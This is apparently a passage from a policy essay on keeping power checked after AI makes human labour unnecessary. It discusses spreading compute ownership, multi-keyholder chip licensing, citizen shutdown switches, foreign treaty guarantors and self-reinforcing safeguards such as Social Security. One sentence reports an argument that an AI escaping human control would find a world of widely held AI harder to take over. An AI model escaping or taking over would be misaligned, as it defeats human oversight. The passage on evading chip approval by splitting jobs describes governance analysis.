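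Colossus 2 is the largest data center by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Huawei site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 should have about 1.2 million. That is less than 6% of the computing capacity manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and they have sold many more chips since. Computing power is already spread across many buildings, but the authority to decide what those buildings do remains concentrated.

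### Home devices, cooperatives and public data centres

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have a chip that can run powerful models, much as computers went from unaffordable to commonplace. They concede that such chips are still very expensive. If the public had held 30% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, it would have had about 6 million H100-equivalents. That is one for every 22 American households, so most people would have to share.

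People could share ownership of computing power through cooperatives. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in supplying the rest. With federal loans, farmers formed cooperatives and built their own lines, and about 900 electric cooperatives now serve some 42 million people. A compute cooperative could own a regional data centre and let its members elect the board. Few members of electric cooperatives vote in board elections, though, so managers could end up controlling a compute cooperative.

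Public data centres already exist, but they are small or answer to a national government. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, roughly 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. China has planned a much larger network. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres there in 2023. A network that the central government directs can't restrain that government, however many sites it has. Centres that belonged to cities, universities or regions would be better able to do so if their owners had their own budgets and chose their own directors.

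Drago and Laine also suggest "confidential computing", which lets people run private work in someone else's data centre and check that the operator can't read it. This would keep dissidents' data private, but the operator could still cut off their access by closing their accounts or turning off the machines.

### Approval by several independent parties

People could leave the chips in large data centres and spread only the power to authorise their use. A chip could block any very large job unless enough independent keyholders had signed a digital licence for it. The keyholders might include a court, a union federation, a regional government and a body of randomly chosen citizens.

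The number of approvals required matters. Suppose there are five keyholders, a ruler has a 30% chance of gaining control of each one, and each has a 90% chance of approving a worthwhile job.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the ruler controls enough keys | Chance that a worthwhile job goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

The figures apply only if the ruler has to win over each keyholder separately. If one legislature appoints all five, it can replace them in a single day, as El Salvador's did with its constitutional judges.

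The internet's address system already uses a method like this. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the system's master key at two sites. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from outside the organisation, and at least three must attend before anyone can use the key. In February 2020 they had to wait several days because a safe would not open. The delay did no harm to the address system, but a similar one could be dangerous if a hospital network were waiting for its licence.

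AI chips would need stronger locks than they have now. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building controls into chips, partly to enforce export rules, and warned that such controls would need further work to withstand a determined attacker. A government that held the chips would have plenty of time and money to break the locks. Users could also divide one large job into many small ones that need no approval, so someone would have to check for related jobs, which would mean monitoring how people use their compute.

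### Training and running models at scattered sites

Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one place because the chips have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often every few seconds. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up about 20 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than two hours to send it.

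Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections less often. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team published DiLoCo, a method in which each site takes hundreds of training steps alone before comparing results with the others. It matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data, though the team tested it only on small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 chips across three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all the chips were in the United States.

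Losing 17% of the chips' time is tolerable. Scale is a bigger problem, because INTELLECT-1 used roughly 1/350 of the computation that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and did not test the claim. Even if the claim is correct, the network depends on about 34,000 miles of optical fibre, which no group of households could lay. Large companies can also train across several sites without sharing control with anyone, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023.

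Running a finished model is much easier to spread out, because each site can keep a complete copy and answer requests on its own. The cost depends mainly on how many people share a chip. To produce each piece of text, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, and it can serve many users with the same read at nearly the same cost as serving one. A home device would also sit idle most of the day. If each household used its device for one hour a day and a shared chip worked for 18, households would need 18 times as many chips to do the same work, even before counting the savings from serving many people at once.

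Economies of scale are a strong argument against home devices but only a modest one against regional data centres. Regional centres could run existing models, including "open-weight" models, which anyone may download. But the public would still rely on a few companies to train the most capable models unless several regions combined their chips.

### Equipment that citizens could switch off

In Trammell and Ho's extreme version of this idea, each citizen would own particular pieces of valuable equipment, fitted with a device that let the owner direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. If robots did all the work, people could then switch off machines much as workers go on strike.

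Such a strike could do more damage than an ordinary one. In the earlier illustrative economy with easy substitution and 100 units of machinery, a total work stoppage cut output by 17%, but output would fall by 27% if citizens switched off 30% of the machines. They would have to act together, though, and free riding would again be a problem because owners would lose the income from any machine they switched off. If only one owner in ten took part, 3% of the machines would stop.

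Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal may sound "cartoonish" and that putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry "immense risks" if done badly. They describe it mainly to show what tangible control over capital would mean. A hacker or hostile state that took over the switches could stop power stations and hospitals, and blackmailers could threaten individual owners. Allowing only reversible shutdowns, exempting essential services and requiring many owners to act at once would make the system safer, but each limit would also make the owners' threat weaker or slower to carry out.

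Trammell and Ho liken the case for spreading control of the switches to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect the owners' neighbours from oppression as well. Unlike gun owners, switch owners would not need to defeat an army to stop a machine, but a government could install new machines without switches. Trammell and Ho also suggest that the state could fit the switches more cheaply and quickly than millions of small shareholders could. If it did, the government would be designing the switches meant to restrain it, and citizens would need independent engineers to check that they worked.

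### Why a share of compute has to be renewed

Computing capacity is growing so fast that a single handover would soon amount to only a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity rose 2.6-fold in a recent year. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and if that continues, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate.

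If the public receives 30 of 100 units of compute once and nothing afterwards, and the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the public's share falls from 30% to 12% after one year (30 of 250 units) and 4.8% after two (30 of 625). The table compares this with a public that starts with nothing but receives 30% of all new capacity.

| Years later | One handover of 30% | 30% of new capacity, nothing at the start |
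|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 28.1% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that no chips wear out. Within a year, the right to new capacity is worth more than the initial handover. People bargaining over compute should therefore be willing to accept a smaller share now for a reliable share of future chips. If growth slowed to 25% a year, a one-off 30% share would still be about 19% of total capacity after two years, so renewal would be less urgent.

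Giving the public control of some computing power would be expensive. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year on compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Thirty per cent of that is $201 billion, or almost $600 for each American. A government could pay for the public's chips or require companies to hand over part of the capacity they build. The companies would resist, and they might build less capacity or move construction abroad.

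A continuing right to deliveries would also revive the commitment problem, because a ruler could stop them without having to seize anything. The public would have 30% of all compute on the day deliveries stopped but only 12% a year later, so it would have to respond within months. Monthly deliveries would make a breach obvious sooner than annual ones.

### Seizure and dependence on chip makers

A ruler who commands the police can seize chips from their owners, and spreading the chips across many places might not prevent this. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold coins and bars for about $20.67 an ounce, and the government raised the price to $35 the following January. Large numbers of people complied, even though the gold was in homes and bank vaults all over the country. Data centres are much easier to find than gold coins. Epoch AI locates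 them from satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power from their cooling equipment.

Keeping the keys separate from the chips would partly protect against seizure, because seized machines would be useless until somebody broke the locks or coerced the keyholders. Coercion would be harder if some keyholders were in other countries. Spreading the chips across many sites would also force a ruler to act openly and repeatedly, which matters while the police are still people who might refuse. If machines did the policing, dispersing the chips would mostly just delay a ruler.

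Dependence on a few chip makers is harder to overcome. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* shows that the leading designers rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC for advanced wafers and packaging. They also need high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so a small cooperative would have low priority. Even China can't easily build an alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

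Chips that people already have would keep working without the makers' consent, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that they generally last several years. Having so few makers could also help, because a law could reserve part of each maker's output for the public, and inspectors would have only a few companies to watch. But the public would then depend on the governments of the countries where those companies operate, and any of those governments could stop the supply if it was the one people wanted to restrain.

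Electricity gives local people a more immediate form of control. The Carnegie Endowment reports that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are increasingly constraining new US data centres. A town or an electric cooperative could approve a data centre on condition that the public receives part of its compute and some of its keys. This would work best before construction, because a developer needs little from the town once the data centre is finished. Even then, a national government could override the town.

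### Distribution and dangerous capabilities

Spreading powerful AI would also put it within reach of people who want to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Drago and Laine accept this, and they warn that a catastrophe, or even the threat of one, would give governments a reason to put all advanced AI under central control, which people might welcome. Drago and Laine object to proposals for a single national AI project or a worldwide licensing authority because whoever ran either one could later use that control against everyone else.

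They propose making catastrophes harder to cause instead of restricting who has AI. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check what customers are buying, cities would test wastewater for new diseases, and programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. They want governments to pay for this on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. They also argue that it would be harder for an AI system that escaped human control to take over a world where many people had capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast.

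This plan is reasonable if the defences come first. But they could take years to build, and a single mistake with a pathogen could kill millions of people before cities had their testing equipment. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. The argument for distributing AI as a check on power is therefore weaker for models that could help an amateur cause mass deaths.

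Control over large data centres can be spread among keyholders without people having to keep the most capable models at home. Keyholders could refuse a ruler's order to run mass surveillance or a private customer's dangerous job. Requiring their approval for large jobs would not catch someone misusing a small model on one machine, so biological and software defences would still be necessary.

Keyholders would also need rules for emergencies. A government under attack might need to use large amounts of compute before all the keyholders could meet, but a government could also invent an attack as an excuse to remove them. An emergency licence could expire after a few days unless the usual number of keyholders renewed it, and the chips could enforce the deadline as long as nobody broke their locks.

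## Treaties and foreign guarantors

A ruler who can replace every judge and coerce every keyholder at home has much less power over a foreign court or army. People bargaining during the transition to AI might therefore want an external guarantor, a foreign state or international body that commits to enforcing their protections. Outsiders have helped make domestic promises believable in two main ways. Governments have signed treaties that restrain their successors, and foreign powers have protected groups that gave up their weapons.

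### Treaties that bind the next government

The European Convention on Human Rights, negotiated in 1949 and 1950, lets people take their own government to an international court. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik (2000) uses the insurance theory of courts to explain why any government would agree to such a treaty. He argues that limits on the next government are worth more to a new democracy that fears a fascist or communist takeover than to an old one that feels safe.

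Moravcsik compared the positions of 15 governments on whether every member must accept individual complaints and the court's jurisdiction. All six democracies established between 1920 and 1950 (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both to be compulsory. Of the seven older democracies, only Belgium did, and only after a late change of mind. Greece and Turkey, which he classes as not yet stable democracies, were also opposed. Britain's foreign secretary told his negotiators to veto compulsory acceptance of complaints even if they were alone. Both clauses became optional, though every member later accepted them.

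Fifteen governments are a small sample, but the pattern is clear, and reclassifying a doubtful case such as France would not remove it. The pattern may not extend far beyond Europe. In *Why Commit?*, Simmons found little evidence of this motive in data on six core UN human rights treaties, though she still considers it a persuasive explanation of the European system.

Moravcsik's evidence explains why governments signed the convention, but it does not show whether the convention restrained their successors. It did not restrain the Greek officers who seized power in 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them, and investigators found that the regime tortured prisoners. Greece was about to be suspended from the Council of Europe, the organisation responsible for the convention, when it left in December 1969. The dictatorship lasted until 1974.

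According to Moravcsik, most of the convention's founders expected a ruling to work mainly by prompting voters, courts and parliaments at home to respond, rather than by getting foreign governments to enforce it. This has worked well in stable democracies, which usually comply. But people who had lost their leverage to AI could do little in response to a ruling.

### Guarantors for groups that disarm

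Between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars, according to Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). She argues that civil wars are harder to settle because the two sides have to combine their armies, whereas states keep theirs after making peace. Once a side disarms, it can neither survive a surprise attack nor enforce the rest of the agreement, so either side may prefer to keep fighting even if it likes the terms.

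Walter examined 41 civil wars. In six of them an outside power promised to protect the two sides while they carried out the agreement, and all six ended in a settlement. Of the 35 without such a guarantee, 33 ended in victory for one side. The exceptions were Colombia and Yemen, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

These figures exaggerate the effect of a guarantee, because 24 of the 35 wars without one never reached formal negotiations. The gap is still large among the 17 wars that reached negotiations, with settlements in all six that had a guarantee and in two of the eleven (18%) that did not. Walter's book *Committing to Peace*, which covers the years up to 1992, finds that 62% of negotiations produced a signed agreement but that almost half of those agreements were never carried out.

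Guarantors may also choose wars that are already close to ending. Walter counts a settlement as successful if it lasts five years. She counts Sudan's 1972 agreement as a success, which combined detailed provisions for southern self-government with the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise of safety. Ethiopian soldiers deposed the emperor in 1974, Sudan's president broke up the southern region in 1983, and the war resumed. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's rebels disarmed in 1992 under a UN mission that had observers and police but no combat troops.

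People whose work AI replaces would resemble a side that has disarmed, because they would still have the promises but could not punish anyone who broke them. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the forces fighting white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), understood this problem. He told an interviewer in 1977 that he would rather his side controlled the army and had no seats in parliament than had a majority in parliament while its opponents controlled the army.

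The public would be in a worse position than the rebels in two respects. Rebels can keep their rifles until foreign troops arrive, but workers can't easily make employers wait for a treaty before automating. Rebels also need protection mainly until the country has a new government and a shared army, whereas people without leverage would need it indefinitely. If a guarantor had a 5% chance of losing interest each year, it would have a 77% chance of still being committed after five years but only an 8% chance after fifty.

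### What a guarantor needs

Walter argues that a believable guarantor needs a reason of its own to keep the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after outside forces left.

A guarantor of protections against AI would also need to know whether the government was obeying them. Observers can watch an election, but a rule that only human officers may command the police is harder to check, because a government could change the software after the inspectors left. Complaints from citizens and officials would help if people could make them safely.

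The punishment has to hurt rulers, and whether it does depends on what they need from abroad. A government that earned most of its income from its own AI companies could withstand the loss of foreign aid. One that rented its AI from another country would be more vulnerable, because the supplier could cut off access. Finally, the guaranteed state must not be able to escape its obligations easily by leaving the treaty.

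### The minority treaties and the guarantee of Cyprus

After the First World War, the victors made Poland, Romania, Czechoslovakia and several other states promise equal treatment to their minorities. The League of Nations guaranteed these promises. Minorities could send it petitions, but only a member of the League's Council could formally raise a violation, and members seldom wanted to quarrel with an ally by doing so. Britain and France accepted no such obligations. In 1934 Poland announced that it would stop cooperating until every country had the same duties, and it suffered no penalty.

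A separate treaty for Upper Silesia, a region divided between Germany and Poland, worked better for a time. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish man who had lost his job there, petitioned the League, and Germany suspended its anti-Jewish laws in the region. Germany had a reason to comply, because the same treaty protected Germans on the Polish side. The treaty expired in July 1937, and the Nazi government then applied the laws there.

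Cyprus had guarantors with much more military power. When it became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution, which gave Turkish Cypriots, about 18% of the population, 30% of the seats in parliament and a vice-president with a veto. If the three could not agree on a joint response to a violation, each could act alone, but only to restore the constitutional arrangement. Power-sharing collapsed amid violence in 1963, and none of the three guarantors restored it. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup aimed at uniting the island with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later and kept advancing in August, after the coup had failed. Its troops still hold more than a third of the island. Britain had military bases on Cyprus but did not intervene to stop either side.

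Cyprus's three guarantors knew what was happening and had the means to act. Two of them, Greece and Turkey, cared intensely about Cyprus, but mainly because of their own communities there and their own security. A strong and lasting interest in a country is therefore not enough, because the guarantor may want something other than what it promised to protect.

### European money and Article 7

The European Union (EU) can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its main treaty, but only after all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began proceedings against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began them against Hungary in 2018. Each government could protect the other with its veto, and neither country ever lost its vote.

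Money was easier to withhold because no single government could block the decision. At the end of 2022, EU governments suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding (Law Society of Ireland, *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, 2026). But Hungary could put pressure on the EU too. In December 2023, the Commission released a separate €10.2 billion on the eve of a summit where Hungary had said it would tie decisions on Ukraine to its funds (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). The Commission said a judicial reform had met its conditions. In 2026, Hungary held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months (Liboreiro, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*, 2026).

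Voters, not the EU, removed both governments, Poland's in 2023 and Hungary's in April 2026. The EU's freeze on funds may have helped, since the opposition in both countries promised to recover the money. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, told the European Parliament in November that Viktor Orbán could not have built his "mafia state" without EU funds and that he lost soon after they stopped. But his defeat came more than three years after the suspension. Dobrev also accused the European Parliament's main centre-right group, to which Orbán's party belonged until 2021, of looking away for more than a decade. A guarantor run by politicians may be slow to punish their allies.

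Hungary's new government changed more than a hundred laws, besides the constitutional amendments. In October the EU lifted its suspension of €6.3 billion, but only €4.2 billion was still recoverable, according to Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli* (2026). Ordinary Hungarians therefore paid part of the penalty for Orbán's conduct. About €2.2 billion remains frozen over academic freedom. tportal reports that the European Parliament is due to vote in December on ending the Article 7 proceedings, which would need a two-thirds majority. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) quotes an Orbán ally who called the proceedings blackmail.

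The guarantor's rules may also weaken. Italy's government wants the EU to drop rule-of-law conditions from its 2028 to 2034 budget, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026). The Hungarian and Polish cases are still the most encouraging ones considered here. But to the extent that the sanctions worked, they did so by giving voters another reason to remove a government, and that works only if the government still has to obey the voters.

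### Three states that left ECOWAS

For decades, regional organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America mostly refused to interfere in their members' politics. *Trading Sovereignty for Self-Determination* examines why many of them began responding to coups and attacks on democracy. The West African bloc ECOWAS went furthest in The Gambia in January 2017, when President Yahya Jammeh refused to leave office after losing an election. Troops, mostly from Senegal, crossed the border, and he left the country two days later.

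The same approach failed against military governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to invade, and Nigeria cut off electricity, but the soldiers stayed in power. In January 2024 the three governments announced they would leave the bloc, and they formally left a year later. By then ECOWAS had lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, and it kept trade and travel open. The rulers therefore lost little by leaving, but their citizens lost access to a regional court where they could sue their governments.

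The Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal, whereas the three Sahel states could support one another and turn to Russia for military help. Hungary had more to lose by leaving the EU, since it would have lost funding and free access to its largest market. A guarantee is therefore much stronger if leaving also means giving up something rulers need. AI could change what rulers need. If a country's economy ran on foreign chips and models, a treaty could make their supply depend on respect for citizens' rights. Such a treaty would be much harder to enforce against a country that made its own chips and models.

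### If every public loses leverage at once

In most of these cases, the guarantor and the guaranteed state did not lose their need for people at the same time. AI might cause all the major states to lose it within a few years. A foreign government that no longer feared its own voters, workers or soldiers would be under little pressure to spend money or risk a war to protect those of another country. The withdrawal of federal troops from the American South shows how quickly an enforcer can lose interest even while it still needs its own public.

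Having several guarantors would then help much less than it seems to, because the same advance in AI could weaken the public in every guarantor country at once. As with the keyholders for computing power, several guarantors are safer than one only if they are unlikely to fail together.

Countries will probably automate at different speeds, so some publics might keep their leverage after others have lost it. But the governments that still answered to their people would tend to be those with the weakest AI. They might be willing to enforce a guarantee but lack the power to do so, and the leading AI states, which could enforce it, would be unwilling.

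Governments might also help one another against their own people. Moravcsik notes that international commitments can stabilise autocracies as well as democracies, citing the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe. In 1849 Russia sent an army to help Austria's emperor crush a revolution in Hungary. Rulers who depended on AI could similarly promise each other surveillance systems or robotic police.

### Why rivals might still restrain one another

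States compete even when they have nothing to fear from their own people. A government might worry that a rival's automated police could become an invading army, which would give it a selfish reason to demand inspections and limits. Two rivals could accept the same rule, as Germany and Poland did in Upper Silesia, and each comply so that the other would too. This kind of guarantee doesn't depend on either public having leverage over its government.

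Rivalry has sometimes improved people's rights as well. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, telling it that racial segregation was supplying material for communist propaganda. But the United States was then competing for the support of other countries' governments and populations. If those populations no longer mattered to the balance of power, a reputation for treating people well would be less useful.

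Rival governments have stronger reasons to limit each other's weapons than to protect each other's citizens. A treaty that capped autonomous weapons might help the public because rulers would still need human soldiers, but a treaty between two states to share AI revenue with their citizens would offer neither government much security. Rivalry could also make citizens lose leverage sooner, if each side automated its army because it feared the other would do so first. People would therefore do better to tie their protections to limits that rival governments already want, such as inspections of military AI, than to rely on foreign sympathy.

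### What existing AI agreements promise citizens

The most relevant treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must take measures to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions and must provide remedies for human rights violations. But the convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies' use of AI. The convention creates no court where citizens can bring complaints, and a government can leave on about three months' notice.

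The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is stronger because it is binding law in every member state, and the Commission can sue governments that fail to apply it. It bans some forms of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for certain serious crimes and threats. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including some that a ruler would most need to replace human soldiers. Declarations from international summits, such as the one 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, create no legal rights.

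Citizens can also use older treaties to challenge a government's use of AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow police had violated the rights of a peaceful protester, Nikolay Glukhin. The police had apparently used facial recognition to trace him before arresting him in the metro. By the time of the ruling, the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had stopped carrying out the court's judgments.

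None of these agreements guarantees citizens a share of AI income or control over computing power. They also don't require any foreign government to act if a ruler uses AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order.

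## Safeguards that create their own defenders

James Madison doubted that written limits alone could restrain a government. In February 1788, while defending the proposed US Constitution, he asked in *Federalist 48* whether it was enough to define each branch's powers and trust "parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Later that year he told Thomas Jefferson that if a rebellion alarmed the public enough, "no written prohibitions on earth" would stop the government from suspending the right to challenge imprisonment in court.

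Madison preferred to give power to people who would have their own reasons to uphold the rules. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) notes that this works only if those people's interests match the rules and nobody can easily take their power away, and that Madison never explained why either should be true. A self-reinforcing safeguard helps with both problems because it strengthens the people who want to keep it. But if their power depends on strikes or on soldiers' refusal to obey, AI could weaken them however well the safeguard worked.

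### When citizens can enforce a limit together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler decides whether to violate the rights of group A, group B, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. One group alone can't stop the ruler, but the two together can remove him.

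Suppose the ruler seizes property from B. He gains 5 and B loses 6, because seizing property wastes some of it. A group loses 1 by resisting, and the ruler loses 20 if he loses office. The last column shows what the ruler would get if AI made resistance harmless to him.

| Who resists | Group A | Group B | Ruler today | Ruler if resistance is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | −6 | +5 | +5 |
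| Only A | −1 | −6 | +5 | +5 |
| Only B | 0 | −7 | +5 | +5 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −20 | +5 |

When the ruler robs only group B, group A does better by staying at home, whatever B does. B therefore expects no help and gives in, and the ruler keeps the property. If he robbed both groups at once, each would gain by resisting as long as it expected the other to join in, so robbing one at a time is safer for him.

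A has a reason to help B only if A might be the next victim. Suppose B will help A later only if A helps now, and A values 10 in the next period as much as 9 today. Helping is then worthwhile if A's chance of being robbed in each later period is above about 2%. The ruler can raise that threshold to almost 7% by offering A 2 of the 5 he took from B, on the condition that A doesn't help B.

The groups must also agree on what counts as a violation, since A may regard the seizure as an ordinary tax. With these numbers, the ruler can expect to lose by robbing B once the chance of joint resistance passes 20%. A clear written rule can raise that chance by serving as what economists call a focal point, a shared reference that lets each group know the other can see the breach too. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution has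 to provide focal points and also lower the stakes of politics for both citizens and elites. A rule that a human officer must command every police unit would be a better focal point than a promise of "appropriate oversight", which each group could interpret differently.

People may not agree on such rules until something has gone badly wrong. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often form out of crises, using England's Glorious Revolution as a main example. A crisis over AI might produce equally clear rules, but only after people had lost the power to enforce them.

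In the table's last column, the ruler gains 5 whatever the groups do, so even perfect agreement between them doesn't help, and B ends up with −7 if it resists. But deterrence would fail before resistance became this ineffective. If joint resistance no longer removed the ruler but still cost him 4, he would go ahead because he would still be 1 better off.

In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. They argue that a democracy survives only if everyone able to disrupt it has a reason not to. Dockworkers and soldiers have that ability today. If they lost it, a constitution could be stable without offering them anything.

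Rulers with AI would probably still need a few people. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies leaders who need supporters to win power but are tempted not to reward them afterwards. Supporters foresee this, so a leader can recruit more of them by organising them into a court that could bring him down. A ruler with AI might make this arrangement with a few dozen generals, engineers and company owners, and leave out everyone else.

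### Why the powerful keep inconvenient promises

Levinson describes several other reasons why powerful people keep rules they dislike. One is reciprocity, in which each side keeps the rules so that its rivals will too, as in the insurance theory of courts. Reciprocity works only while the contest continues, so a company that expected AI to give it a permanent lead would have little reason to keep its promises to rivals.

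People also invest in the arrangements they have. Politicians build parties to suit the electoral system, and campaign groups hire lawyers who know the courts. They would lose much of that investment if the rules changed, so they defend rules they might not have chosen. These investments grow with time, so safeguards that start early have an advantage. Habit also protects existing rules, since after a few decades many people can't imagine doing things differently.

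Finally, some arrangements give power to people who benefit from them. Levinson's examples include the US tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners and lenders defend fiercely. He also compares a carbon tax with tradable permits as ways to cut greenhouse gases. The tax may be more efficient, but permits give companies a valuable asset, so those companies will lobby to keep the system. A tax on AI use would have a similar weakness to the carbon tax, because AI companies would want to abolish it and few other people would notice if it ended, unless they received the revenue as a separate payment.

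Levinson thinks institutions may last longer than individual policies because they settle many questions at once. He imagines a university department whose members might never agree on whom to hire, but who accept an appointments committee because each side expects to win sometimes. Voters who lose an election can accept the result for the same reason, but only if they are uncertain who will win in the future. If the owners of AI systems won every important decision, the losing side would have no reason to value the process, and the winners would not need it.

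Levinson is sceptical of some popular explanations for why such protections last. He asks how poor people who are too weak to keep payments coming could be strong enough to defend their right to vote. Part of the answer is that new voters elect politicians who then depend on them. That protects the vote against repeal by ordinary political means, but not against a ruler who ignores elections. Levinson also doubts that one branch of government will reliably restrain another. Since the Second World War, the US Congress has largely left decisions about war to the president, because its members gain more from pleasing their constituents than from defending Congress's power. A legislature might give up control of military AI just as willingly.

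Judges also need powerful defenders. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist Party created new courts and filled them with its supporters, but it gave no one powerful a reason to defend these judges. Jefferson's party repealed the law that created the courts, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into caution.

### How a pension made pensioners powerful

Social Security, the US public pension, has almost no formal protection. Congress could abolish it by ordinary law, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that people who pay into it don't acquire a property right to the benefits. Yet it has proved harder to cut than many constitutional rights. It has what Levinson calls functional entrenchment, which comes from political barriers to change, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which comes from legal ones.

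In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell used decades of surveys and found that older Americans went from being the least politically active age group to the most active as Social Security grew. The pension gave them more money and, by letting them retire, more time for politics. It also gave them a shared interest, which made them worth organising. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who usually take less part in politics but depended most on the payments. When the Reagan administration proposed deep cuts for people who retired early in 1981, the Senate rejected them by 96 votes to 0.

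The constituency protected its current members best. The 1983 rise in the pension age, for example, spared everyone over about 45.

Campbell found the opposite effect among people on welfare. They participated in politics even less than their low incomes would suggest, which she attributes to the demeaning process of proving they qualified. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash welfare programme with grants that limited most families to five years of federal aid. The design of a payment therefore matters as much as its size. A regular AI dividend for everyone would resemble Social Security, while a payment to people who could prove they had lost their jobs to AI would be closer to welfare.

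Social Security took a long time to build this support. Congress created it in 1935, monthly payments began in 1940, and the 96–0 vote came in 1981. An AI dividend that began in 2028 might still have weak defenders when people needed them, even if AI progressed slowly. A ruler can also break up a constituency. Levinson mentions James Michael Curley, a Boston mayor who reportedly used hostile rhetoric and redistribution to drive richer opponents out of the city, leaving an electorate that favoured him.

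### Can people who do not work stay protected?

Retired people are the best evidence that a society can keep supporting people whose work it doesn't need. Trammell and Ho describe how such support might continue after full automation. Today, if one rich person evades tax, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue him. They keep paying because they would be punished in the same way. The owners of AI systems could keep one another paying like this indefinitely, and part of the tax revenue could go to everybody else.

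Trammell and Ho see why people might want a stronger guarantee. The same reasoning would allow a world with no taxes, in which robot owners cooperated only with other owners who gave generously to the population. Nobody proposes relying on that, because a shock or a new agreement among the owners could end it. The tax version has the same weakness, since people who aren't owners depend on a bargain they have no part in.

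The usual reply to the example of pensioners is that their votes count partly because workers and soldiers could refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored elections. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no working majority to support them.

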